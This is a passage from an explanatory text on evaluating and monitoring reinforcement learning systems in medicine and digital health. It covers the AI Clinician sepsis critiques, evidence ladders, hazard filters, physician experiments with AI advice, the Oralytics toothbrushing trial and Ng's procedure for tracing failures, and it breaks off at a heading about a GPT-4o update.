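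The original code was not yet public, so they wrote their own version. They trained it with one-hour time steps on data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was often below the usual target.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for giving no drugs was meaningless, because the method had kept only patients who received no drugs, and those were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias did not explain the AI Clinician's score, because a program that benefited from it would mostly recommend doing nothing, and theirs recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. They also objected to the narrower group of patients, which left out the decision whether to start treatment.

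The reply is right about the no-drugs policy, but it also concedes that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. The error was obvious in this case because the policy was absurd. A policy that does recommend drugs can also score well because of a few unusual patients, like the six survivors behind the advice for the surgery patient in the previous section. The AI Clinician didn't train on the importance sampling score, but the team used that score to choose the best of its 500 policies, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours policies that scored well by luck.

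Another popular test plots deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If deaths are lowest where the gap is zero, the policy looks good. Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. All three plots had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. As in the study of discharge summaries, severity affected both doses and outcomes, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Komorowski and colleagues noted another flaw in their own version, which averaged the gap over a patient's stay. A patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less was counted as having received exactly the recommended dose.

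A simple precaution is to score a few policies that the expert knows are bad. If one of them does well, the team has found a fault in the evaluation or the reward. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a retrospective study of herbal prescriptions, a policy of always giving the most intensive treatment had an estimated reward of 0.864, compared with 0.552 for the learned policy and 0.063 for the clinicians. The raw reward didn't include the burden of treatment, so more intensive treatment always scored better.

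### Six stages of evidence

In September 2026, Zhao published a six-stage "evidence ladder" for reinforcement learning in healthcare. A good result at one stage doesn't make up for a missing result at a lower stage. The last column of the table adds what a domain expert can contribute.

| Stage | Question | Expert's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the description fit the clinical task? | Justify the states, actions and reward, and name rules the system may never break |
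| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Name missing confounders and dates when practice changed |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Supply simple clinical rules to compare it with, and reject impossible values |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Say which changes are plausible and which patients to examine separately |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in real use? | Judge live advice, and decide when staff may override it |
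| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Review incidents and changes in care |

At the estimation stage, Zhao asks for at least two families of estimators, along with effective sample sizes and the share of decisions that the data can't support. The study should report any disagreement between the estimators as a finding. Estimators that agree may still share a wrong assumption.

Prospective testing can begin with a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations for current patients but the staff treating them don't see its advice. Physicians can then review recommendations based on the data as they arrive, including late test results and missing readings. A silent trial can't show how staff would respond to the advice. Testing their response requires limited use and then a controlled study.

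Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" that names the highest stage a system has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for a clinical result. The ladder comes from a narrative review, and nobody has tested whether teams that follow it build safer systems. It does make gaps visible, such as when a team has ten estimates of a policy's value but no physician has justified the reward.

### Changing the assumptions to see whether the advice changes

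Many choices in a formulation have several defensible options. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the researcher changes one choice, retrains the policy and counts how often its recommendations differ. The expert then reviews the differences, because a slightly larger dose of fluid may not matter, while starting a vasopressor usually does. The researcher should first retrain the policy changing only the random starting point. Most of the recommendations from Gottesman and colleagues' policies changed when they did this, so the effect of changing the reward would have been hard to distinguish from random variation.

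Zhao wants teams to make sensitivity to the reward a main analysis. If a small change in the reward weights leads to very different advice, the specification has a problem that picking the policy with the best score doesn't solve.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how sensitive learned policies are to the reward. They used records of 1,118 intensive care admissions of Dutch COVID-19 patients to learn how to choose two ventilator settings: the oxygen level and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Their reward combined short-term signs of good breathing with final outcomes such as death and length of stay. Nobody knew the right balance between the two, so the team trained policies with six weightings.

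They trained 69,120 models, made two policies from each, and found 17,182 that scored well under the reward used in training. They then scored each one under the other five reward weightings, a step they call *cross off-policy evaluation*. Only 56% still did well, and the other 44% would have looked successful in a study that used a single reward.

This test checks whether one fixed policy keeps its good score. It doesn't show whether training with another reward would produce different advice, so a team should check that too. With 138,240 candidate policies and about 335 admissions available for testing, some policies would have passed every test by luck. Testing the finalists on new patients would help.

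Earlier studies of one-hour and four-hour steps showed that the time step also matters, and the choice of patients can matter as much. Jeter and colleagues compared the AI Clinician's dose plots for its two databases. In one, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the program recommended died nearly twice as often as those who received the recommended amount, but in the other the same shortfall made no difference. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the first test set was much smaller (3,417 patients against 80,257) and noisier, and that physicians don't know whether too little fluid is harmful in sepsis. Both points are fair, but a physician would want to know which plot applies to her hospital before following advice to give more fluid.

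### Hazards that clinicians define

Experts who can't say which treatment is best may still agree that some are dangerous. To test the AI Clinician, Festor, Jia and colleagues had clinicians define four hazards, then counted how often each occurred in 984,269 retrospective data points (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). Pressures in the table are in mmHg.

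| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Times the condition occurred | How often clinicians gave the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
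| Normal arterial pressure, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid, and high pressure in the central veins | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician recommended the hazardous treatment less often than clinicians gave it in three of the four situations, with no clear difference in the third row. The team then retrained the program, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision. Across all four situations, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original program recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

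A physician might have expected the number to fall much further. The team chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error, and a penalty still allows the program to select a hazardous option whenever the predicted gain elsewhere is larger. Zhao advises against using only large negative rewards for treatments that should never be recommended. A filter that blocks those treatments would reduce the number to zero.

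But a strict filter depends on how it defines hazardous treatment. If a definition labels leaving low blood pressure untreated as hazardous, and clinicians do so more than half the time, the definition should be re-examined. Festor and colleagues found that these patients were generally less ill, so the staff may have tolerated low pressure on purpose. Some were probably dying and receiving comfort care. Similarly, patients with a certain kind of bleeding around the brain may need high blood pressure. A sensible compromise is to block a flagged treatment unless a physician confirms a reason for it.

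The estimated values in the same study are also suspect. The original program scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. If survival and death were still worth 100 and −100, these scores would mean that almost none of the original program's patients would die and that half of the clinicians' patients did. In fact, about a fifth of the clinicians' patients died. The counts of hazards are much easier to interpret, because a physician can look up the cases.

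Physicians may also stop unsafe advice at the bedside. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive care physicians, who treated a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis in six scenarios. The researchers made up the "AI" advice. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also rejected 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the study doesn't show how many milder errors physicians would catch.

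### Filtering and inspecting a policy

Roggeveen and colleagues added a filter that lets their policy move each ventilator setting by only one level at a time. A separate rule governs when the policy may recommend taking the patient off the ventilator. A sudden large change can harm an unstable patient, and small changes give staff time to see the effect. But the filter can also block a large change that a patient urgently needs, so the physician has to be free to make a larger change than the policy recommends.

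The team then inspected the policies that had passed the numerical tests. One model was in the top 10% and had scored well under every weighting, but it rated one combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure far below all others. Its recommendations for individual patients mostly looked reasonable, but a policy based on it would rarely have recommended that combination, even for patients who needed it. The team thought this bias could rule out clinical use.

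To find decisions worth inspecting, the researchers calculated *delta-Q*, the model's estimated return for its own recommendation minus its estimate for what the physician did. Delta-Q was largest where physicians had used low oxygen and low pressure. The team suggests that care in this range has the most room for improvement, but the model may be wrong there. Without the filter, delta-Q can never be negative, because the policy always picks the treatment with the highest estimated return. Delta-Q is a good way to choose cases for a physician to review, but it can't show whether the model or the treating physician was right.

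During such a review, physicians should write down their own plan before they see the program's. They should also judge some pairs of plans without knowing which came from the program. Otherwise, a persuasive recommendation may change their idea of good care, or they may reject it because they distrust computers in general.

### Sepsis advice in complex cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) combines a retrospective test, an expert panel and an experiment with physicians. The study's system uses a neural network trained on 21,065 patients, rather than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to find the 100 past cases most like the current one. It groups these cases by the treatment given over the next four hours. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid with three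 about vasopressors. The system ranks the treatments by the share of patients in each group who died in hospital and recommends the one with the lowest death rate.

The system therefore doesn't plan a sequence of treatments, but it makes the same kind of recommendation as the AI Clinician. It also shares some of the AI Clinician's weaknesses, including confounding by severity and small samples (about eight past cases per treatment on average).

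The team scored the advice on 6,928 other patients with weighted importance sampling. The reward combined survival with changes in organ failure. They then repeated the calculation for complex cases, which they defined in four ways.

| Patients | Value of the advice minus value of clinicians' care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
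| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Severe organ failure | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

Overall, the advice scored clearly above the clinicians' care. It scored below their care in three of the four complex groups, but the differences were too small to show that it was worse. Its advantage was significantly smaller for patients with widely differing treatments and for those with abnormal results than for other patients. Severe illness alone didn't have this effect. The overall average alone would have hidden the weakness in the cases where physicians most want help.

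For the experiment, the team wrote detailed descriptions of six complex cases based on real patients. Five intensive care specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, rated every possible treatment from 1 (most likely harmful) to 7 (most likely helpful) without seeing the system's output. The treatments with the highest panel score in each case counted as optimal. The team registered its plan in advance. Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each made treatment decisions for four to six of the cases. The team randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, which appeared on all but one case.

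| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No advice format differed significantly from unaided decisions. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it led to significantly better choices than showing the options to avoid. So the study doesn't establish that this system helps physicians, although the single recommendation may still help.

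More strikingly, physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself (56.3% versus 31.8%). When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these neighbours were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that advice the physicians disagreed with made them reconsider the case, but only seven participants wrote that it had. The best treatment also happened to be close to some of the poor recommendations, which may have affected the result because there were only six cases.

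The physicians didn't reliably recognise bad advice. They chose the exact treatment the system recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they could see the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Testing only the system's output would not show when physicians copy its advice or when they correct it.

### When the experts disagree

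The 47.1% figure could mean that critical care physicians often choose badly in complex cases, or that they disagree with the panel for good reasons. Without advice, physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and the panel rated at least three treatments per case as likely to help somewhat. A choice just below the top score counted as a failure, although the team got consistent results when it analysed the full ratings.

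Sepsis makes such disputes hard to settle. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of treatment on an individual patient as "largely unknowable", even though treatments clearly matter on average. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* adds that one decision can be better than another even if a clinician can't know it at the time. A patient who dies after the recommended treatment might also have died after any other.

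Adding experts to a panel helps only if they make different mistakes. If five physicians are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But if they all learned the same mistaken rule, the majority will repeat it. For example, Komorowski and colleagues say that physicians often give too much fluid. A panel with this habit would have rated a program lower for recommending less.

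Jeter and colleagues argued that two-thirds of the patients had no need for Komorowski and colleagues' program because their physicians had never given them vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this treats doctors as the gold standard. They cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressors brought shock under control more often. The trial supports earlier treatment in general, but not the particular doses or patients the program would choose.

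Expert panels, past outcomes and randomised trials suit different questions. A panel can identify obvious dangers before any patient is at risk and explain its reasons, but it can't show that a new treatment is better than the one the experts already favour. Past outcomes can contradict the experts, although analyses of them are open to confounding and may depend on a few dozen patients. A randomised trial deals with both problems, but it takes years and tests only one version of a system.

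If a panel's assessment differs from the one based on records, the physician and researcher should examine the cases where the two differ most. Averaging the assessments would hide these differences, which may point to a confounder, an entry the researcher misinterpreted, or a treatment that deserves a trial.

### Trials of learned treatment advice

A trial that measures deaths has to be large. Researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%. A hospital can't run a trial of that size every time a team changes the reward.

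Researchers can turn a policy's main recommendation into a simple rule and test the rule. In the retrospective OVISS study, researchers trained a reinforcement learning model to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, usually a second drug for raising blood pressure. ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) reports that they trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and validated it on more than 10,000 others. According to a summary by Lesnick, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. The model also recommended starting vasopressin earlier, when patients were on lower doses of the first drug. The adjusted odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the model's recommendations.

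That comparison has the same weakness as the dose plots, because patients whose care matched the advice may have differed from the others in ways the adjustment did not account for. The model's advice on vasopressin also differed from the clinicians' decisions for at least 56% of patients. Lesnick called the study interesting but not practice-changing.

Two trials are designed to test whether giving vasopressin earlier helps patients. The University of Aberdeen describes VASSPR, which randomises groups of patients to a lower or higher threshold for adding vasopressin. MedPath's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a pilot that uses software in the hospital's record system to assign patients to early or standard treatment. Both trials use fixed rules rather than a learned policy, so if early vasopressin helps, the result will support the general direction of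 the OVISS advice but not its choices for individual patients.

Trials are easier when the outcome is frequent and quick to measure. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with senior physicians at setting insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports that 149 adults at three centres took part and that the system was *noninferior*, meaning it was not worse than the physicians by more than a margin set in advance. AJMC (2025) cautions that all the hospitals were in China and that the trial was too short to show long-term control. The trial ended in September 2022 and its results appeared in May 2025, and a team could have replaced the system several times in between.

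*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* tested a reinforcement learning system first in simulation, then by having experts compare its doses with physicians' doses without knowing which were which, and finally on 16 hospital patients. The patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycemia. But the trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from regular meals and close attention in hospital. The developers called it a feasibility trial and asked for larger studies.

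## Monitoring the assumptions after deployment

A formulation that was right at launch can become wrong later, and some errors appear only when real people use the system. Each assumption on the written list is paired with an observation that would refute it. After launch, someone with the authority to stop the system has to record the data that could contain these observations and read the data regularly.

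### What to record and who should read it

For a system that advises physicians on sepsis treatment, a monitoring plan could look like this:

| Record | What it tests | Who reviews it, and how often | Reason to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input, with the time it reached the system | Whether the state is complete and up to date | Automatic checks at every decision, researcher weekly | A vital input is missing or impossible |
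| The action offered, its probability, and the action taken | Whether actions take effect as assumed | Researcher and nurse, weekly | The log doesn't match the bedside |
| Overrides, with reasons | What the formulation leaves out | Physician, weekly | One recommendation that would have caused serious harm |
| Predicted and actual outcomes | The dynamics | Researcher and physician, monthly | Outcomes far worse than predicted |
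| All of these by patient group | Whether the assumptions hold for everyone | Physician and someone outside the team, monthly | Clear harm in any group |

An override log is most useful if physicians pick from a few reasons that each match one part of the formulation. "I know something the system doesn't" suggests a gap in the state, "we can't do that here" a problem with the actions, "that isn't what this patient wants" a problem with the reward, and "it won't have that effect" a problem with the dynamics. Physicians give no reason when they accept advice, and those in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues didn't reliably recognise bad advice, so the reviewer should also read a random sample of accepted recommendations.

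Averages can hide a problem in a small group. If physicians override the system's advice for 10% of 1,000 patients, the override rate could be 8% for 900 of them and 28% for the 100 who were already on dialysis.

The team should set its thresholds before launch and allow for chance variation. Suppose the model predicts 40 deaths among 200 patients each month. Even if the prediction is right, about one month in forty will have 52 or more deaths, so a team that pauses the system at 52 would have a false alarm roughly one year in four. The team could instead have a physician review the cases at 52 deaths and pause the system only at 57, which chance alone rarely produces. During a pause, staff return to usual care. Any reviewer should be able to pause the system, but restarting it should require both the physician and the researcher to agree.

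Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, recommend saving the states, actions and rewards, the probability of each action, the random seeds and every version of the code, because teams can't always reconstruct these later. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, propose feeding an old state from such a log back into the program to check that it makes the same decision. Researchers can also use the saved probabilities in off-policy evaluation instead of having to estimate them.

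### The formulation behind Oralytics

Much of this advice comes from work on Oralytics, a system that encourages adults at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Participants get a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, a reinforcement learning program decides whether the app should send a message, such as feedback on recent brushing.

Dental and behavioural experts placed the two decisions before each participant's usual morning and evening brushing, when they thought a message would have the most influence. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the experts and researchers first wanted to use a detailed measure of brushing quality as the reward, but the toothbrush often couldn't supply it, because its dock had to be plugged in and the person had to stand within a few feet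 of the dock. They settled on brushing time, capped at 180 seconds so that the program wouldn't encourage over-brushing. The final reward also subtracts the seconds spent pressing too hard (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The state contains four facts: whether it is morning or evening, how well the participant brushed over the past week, how many messages they received that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The team also wanted to use the morning's brushing for the evening decision, but those data might not arrive in time.

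People may stop responding if they get too many messages. A program that plans ahead could in principle learn this, but the team thought 140 decisions per participant, with very noisy brushing data, were too few. They chose a contextual bandit, which learns only from each decision's own reward, and put an estimate of the later harm into that reward:

reward = brushing score − burden

The burden is zero if the program sends nothing. If it sends a message, the burden is the sum of two penalties:

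- ξ₁ if the participant's recent brushing averages more than 111 seconds and they received messages at more than about half of recent decisions
- ξ₂ if they received messages at more than about 80% of recent decisions, however well they brush

The experts chose these thresholds. They took 111 seconds from the median in an earlier study and expected good brushers to tire of messages sooner. The researchers set the sizes of the penalties in simulation. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) outline the procedure in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*. Suppose both penalties are 100, as in the team's early experiments. If someone averages 120 seconds and has had messages 60% of the time, another message is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds of brushing. There is no penalty for sending it to someone who has had messages equally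 often but averages 60 seconds.

The simulations used brushing data from a study that sent no messages, so the team had to guess how much a message helps and how quickly people lose interest, and the penalties are only as reliable as those guesses. The main trial also hardly tested the 80% threshold, because the system sent messages at only 34% of decisions.

### What the pilot changed

In spring 2023, the team ran a pilot with 10 people. They used 35 days of data from each of nine participants to help simulate how often people would open the app and to set the program's *prior*, its starting estimate of when a message helps.

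The pilot's estimates contradicted the experts. For a morning decision about someone with middling values for recent brushing and messages, the average estimate was that a message reduced brushing by about 57 seconds if the person hadn't opened the app the day before. If they had, the estimate was 53 seconds higher, a loss of about 5 seconds. The experts believed that a message might do nothing but could not make the next brushing worse, so the team replaced the −57 with zero but kept the 53-second increase for opening the app.

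Overruling the pilot was defensible, since the team had fitted 15 numbers to each of nine people's noisy data. But the 53 was measured relative to the −57, so together they implied that a message had almost no effect on people who had opened the app. The team replaced the −57 with zero and kept the 53, which made the starting estimate for these people a gain of 53 seconds per message. The program could still correct this, because the prior allowed for wide uncertainty and the estimates were updated every week. A written list of assumptions should include the pilot estimate as evidence against "a message never reduces brushing".

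### Alarms and fallback rules in the main trial

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles took part, each for 70 days and 140 decisions. An engineering fault corrupted the saved data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

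An automatic system watched for faults and emailed the engineers. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, sort faults into three levels:

- Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example by sending far too many messages. They need immediate attention.
- Yellow faults stop the program from learning or from tailoring its decisions, for example because data are missing. Engineers have more time to repair them.
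- Green faults need documentation so that later analyses can allow for them.

The team set fallback rules in advance, which made many faults less serious. Every morning, the program drew up a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, because a phone received new decisions only when its owner opened the app. If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one. If the program couldn't build a schedule from its policy, it gave each message a 50% chance of being sent. If new data were malformed, the program stored them but didn't learn from them.

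The published log lists seven faults on 15 lines, and the team used all three rules. The program's server went down for two days in November, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January, affecting 24. Their phones followed the last schedule. Another fault appeared as the trial grew, because the program made more requests for data than another component accepted. Five lines of the log are dated late 2024, after the trial had ended, which must be a mistake for 2023.

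The automatic alarms didn't catch everything. Staff checked message counts on a dashboard every day, and once they noticed that only a few participants had any messages scheduled. A component outside the learning program had stopped waiting too early and sent some phones blank schedules. The team classed this fault as green because the learning program had worked correctly, even though participants were left without messages. It would be better to set the severity level by the effect on participants than by which component failed. Similarly, Trella and colleagues report that the program caused no red faults up to spring 2024, but the log leaves out the fault that lost seven participants' data.

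MiWaves, a trial of an app to help 122 young adults use less cannabis, had more automated checks. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants, but the program's list still included them, so it gave some people decisions meant for others. Engineers fixed the fault within a day.

### Whether the design choices held up

After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues built a simulated version of each of the 72 participants and reran the trial 500 times. They first tested the decision to learn one policy from everybody's data instead of a separate policy for each person. The shared policy averaged a brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 for separate policies. The team concludes that sharing was worth it, but a difference of 0.3 seconds has no practical importance.

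They also tested whether the program had learned anything real, since random variation can make a useless message look helpful. For each of 16 situations, they simulated trials in which messages had no effect in that situation and compared the program's estimates with those from the real trial. Three results show the range:

| Situation | What the program seemed to learn | Did it stand out from the simulations? |
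|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor recent brushing, few messages, app not opened | Messages help | Yes |
| Morning, good recent brushing, more messages, app opened | Messages don't help | Yes |
| Morning, poor recent brushing, more messages, app not opened | Messages help | No |

The first two results go against the prior, which favoured messages to people who had opened the app. Weekly learning therefore probably corrected a doubtful starting belief. But the team judged the results from plots, and with 16 situations, one or two may stand out by chance. The simulation also builds in the experts' assumption that a message can't make someone brush worse, so the analysis can't test it. Trella and colleagues left the main question, whether the messages improved brushing, to a separate analysis.

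### Messages that arrived after brushing

Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, re-examined the trial's timestamps. After excluding ten participants whose devices had synchronisation problems, they found 1,808 half-day windows that contained both a message and brushing. In 47.6% of these, the person had brushed before the message arrived, so the message could not have influenced that brushing.

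Part of the cause may be the timing of the messages. The papers from 2024 describe messages as arriving up to an hour before a participant's usual brushing time, while Gullapalli and colleagues describe them as arriving at that time. If people brush early as often as late, a message at the usual time comes too late half the time, even if their routine never changes. Many participants also brushed at very different times from those they had given at enrolment. On average, participants brushed within an hour after the scheduled message time in only 18% of the windows in which they brushed, and within five hours in 53%.

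The alarms covered software faults and the number of messages, but not this assumption. Checking it would have been easy, because the toothbrush recorded the time of every session and the data usually reached the system by the next day. Two weeks with ten participants would have produced about 50 windows with both a message and brushing. By a rough calculation, that is enough to place the share of messages that arrived after brushing between 30% and 65%. If an entry had included the condition "refuted if more than one message in five arrives after brushing", the assumption would probably have failed within the first two months.

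### Correcting errors in a registered trial

Finding the error early would have left the team with a difficult choice. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance. This trial's entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), appeared ten months before the main trial began. If a team changes the program midway, other scientists can't easily tell what the trial tested. Trella and colleagues call such design decisions a "one-way door".

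The team let the program keep learning during the trial but did not change its state, reward or learning method until the next phase. Engineers still repaired software faults. In MiWaves, a missing label for the time of day gave the program the wrong state, and engineers added the label in two business days. They did not repair a fault that occurred when participants crossed time zones, which affected fewer than 3% of decisions, but they excluded those data from the learning. Adding the label restored the planned formulation, whereas moving the Oralytics messages an hour earlier would have changed that trial's plan.

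Waiting to correct the system is acceptable when a toothbrushing message comes too late, but it wouldn't be for a drug dose. A trial with higher stakes needs a registered stopping rule that returns patients to usual care. The team can then register the corrected system as a new phase. A team running a service outside a trial can correct errors sooner, but it should still number and date each version so that nobody mixes data from different formulations.

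The second phase of Oralytics corrects the timing. The team had planned to start it in spring 2025. MedPath's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* describes a randomised comparison with ordinary oral hygiene instructions, and Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists the trial as enrolling by invitation. A model now predicts when each participant will next brush and schedules the message earlier if the prediction is uncertain:

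message time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

With α = 1 and a prediction of eight o'clock, the message goes out at half past seven if the uncertainty is half an hour, and at six if it is two hours.

Gullapalli and colleagues report early results for the 20 participants who had finished by 20 April 2026. In windows when participants brushed, they did so within three hours of the time scheduled by the new method in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times they had supplied themselves. The difference was not statistically clear when the limit was one or two hours. In the first trial's data, the new method did worse than the fixed times for a participant with a very irregular routine. These figures don't measure whether people brush better.

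In the second phase, the system also switches to sending a message with a fixed 50% chance at each decision, which gives about one message a day. The reward and its burden term therefore no longer affect whether it sends a message. Gullapalli and colleagues don't present this change as a failure of the learned policy.

### When a system changes its own data

A system that keeps learning after deployment uses past data to make decisions. Those decisions affect what people do, and the system then learns from their behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues warn that this feedback loop can turn a small change into a large one.

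This loop may affect the early results from the second phase. If a message leads someone to brush soon afterwards, brushing moves towards the time the model chose, and the model looks more accurate than it is. The accuracy of the participants' own times isn't inflated in this way. Messages are assigned to windows at random, so the researchers could repeat the comparison using only windows without a message. When *SigmaScheduling* (2025) tested uncertainty-based timing on 68 participants from the first trial, it similarly used only brushing times that no message had preceded.

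People also adapt more slowly. If participants get used to the messages, the difference in brushing between decisions with and without a message should shrink from the first week to the tenth. Comparing this difference after weeks with many messages and weeks with few would also test the burden term directly.

Deployment can also make records less accurate. When a hospital system fills in a recommended dose by default, a nurse may accept the entry but set the pump differently. The log then wrongly shows that the nurse followed the recommendation, so the team should compare recorded doses with pump settings again after launch.

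When staff follow a system's advice, they can also reduce the data that would show the advice is wrong. Suppose physicians gave a large volume of fluid to 40% of one group of patients before launch, and the system's advice reduces this to 2%. Of the next 500 such patients, only 10 receive the large volume, probably for unusual reasons. A model retrained on these records may predict outcomes well and still be wrong about what more fluid would have done. In its first trial, Oralytics kept the chance of sending a message between 20% and 80%, so it could always compare sending with not sending. A hospital can't randomise a treatment that its physicians consider dangerous, but it can randomise between two doses they think are equally good. It should also keep the records from before launch separate, because they show what happened when physicians decided without the system.

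## Tracing failures of deployed systems to wrong assumptions

Monitoring can show that a system performs badly, but before the team can repair it, they have to know whether the fault is in the reward, the dynamics or the training. More training won't help if the reward is wrong, for example. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* gives a procedure for telling these faults apart. His example is a helicopter program that learns in a simulator and then flies worse than a human pilot. The program should fly well if the simulator is accurate, the algorithm finds the behaviour with the highest reward, and that behaviour is good flying. If it flies badly, at least one of these assumptions is false.

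### Comparing the expert's score with the system's

The procedure needs two comparisons, shown here with invented average returns.

| Comparison | Result | Main suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The system's predicted return and its return in real use | 60 predicted, 20 in use | State or dynamics |
| The expert's return and the system's, when the expert's behaviour is better | Expert 40, system 55 | Reward function |
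| The expert's return and the system's, when the expert's behaviour is better | Expert 60, system 45 | Optimisation |

If a policy is predicted to score 60 but scores 20 in use, it works in the model of the environment but not in the real one. If a better behaviour would score 40 and the policy's own behaviour scores 55, the reward function scores the worse behaviour higher, so a better algorithm would only produce more of it. If the better behaviour would score 60 and the policy's scores 45, the reward function ranks the two correctly, and the algorithm has failed to find the better one.

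The researcher should first compare the system's predicted return with its real return. Suppose the predicted return is 60, the real return is 20, and the expert gets 40. The algorithm may have found the best policy for a faulty model, but anyone who looks only at the 40 and the 20 will blame the optimisation.

Ng (2022) points out in *Machine Learning Yearning* that the expert's behaviour only has to be better than the system's. He also recommends repeating the test on many errors and counting the results. If the scoring is at fault in 95% of them, even a perfect algorithm would remove only about 5% of the errors.

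### Faults that the comparison can't separate

The physician may also score 60 to the program's 45 because the state leaves out information she uses. If she chose better doses because she could see the patient's skin, more training cannot teach the program to do the same. To check this, the researcher can ask her to decide again using only the program's variables and actions. If her average falls to about 45, the formulation is missing something she needs. If it stays near 60, the optimisation is more likely to be the cause.

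The same result doesn't clear the reward function either. It ranked one pair correctly, but a stronger algorithm might find a loophole worth 80.

Chance can also affect the result of a comparison. An expert may make the better decisions and her patient may still die, which lowers her return even under a good reward function. Suppose returns vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 30. With 10 cases each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 13 points, so a gap of 15 could easily be due to chance. The standard error falls to about 4 points with 100 cases each.

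A drop from 60 to 20 has the most possible causes. The dynamics model may be wrong, the state may lack a variable, the world may have changed, or staff may not have followed the advice. The researcher can start by feeding the model the actions people actually carried out. If it still predicts about 60, the state or the dynamics are wrong. If it predicts about 20, something changed the program's recommended actions before they reached the patient.

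The procedure also depends on knowing which behaviour is better. In the best-documented failure of a live system, the users who tried it and the company's testers disagreed about which was better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

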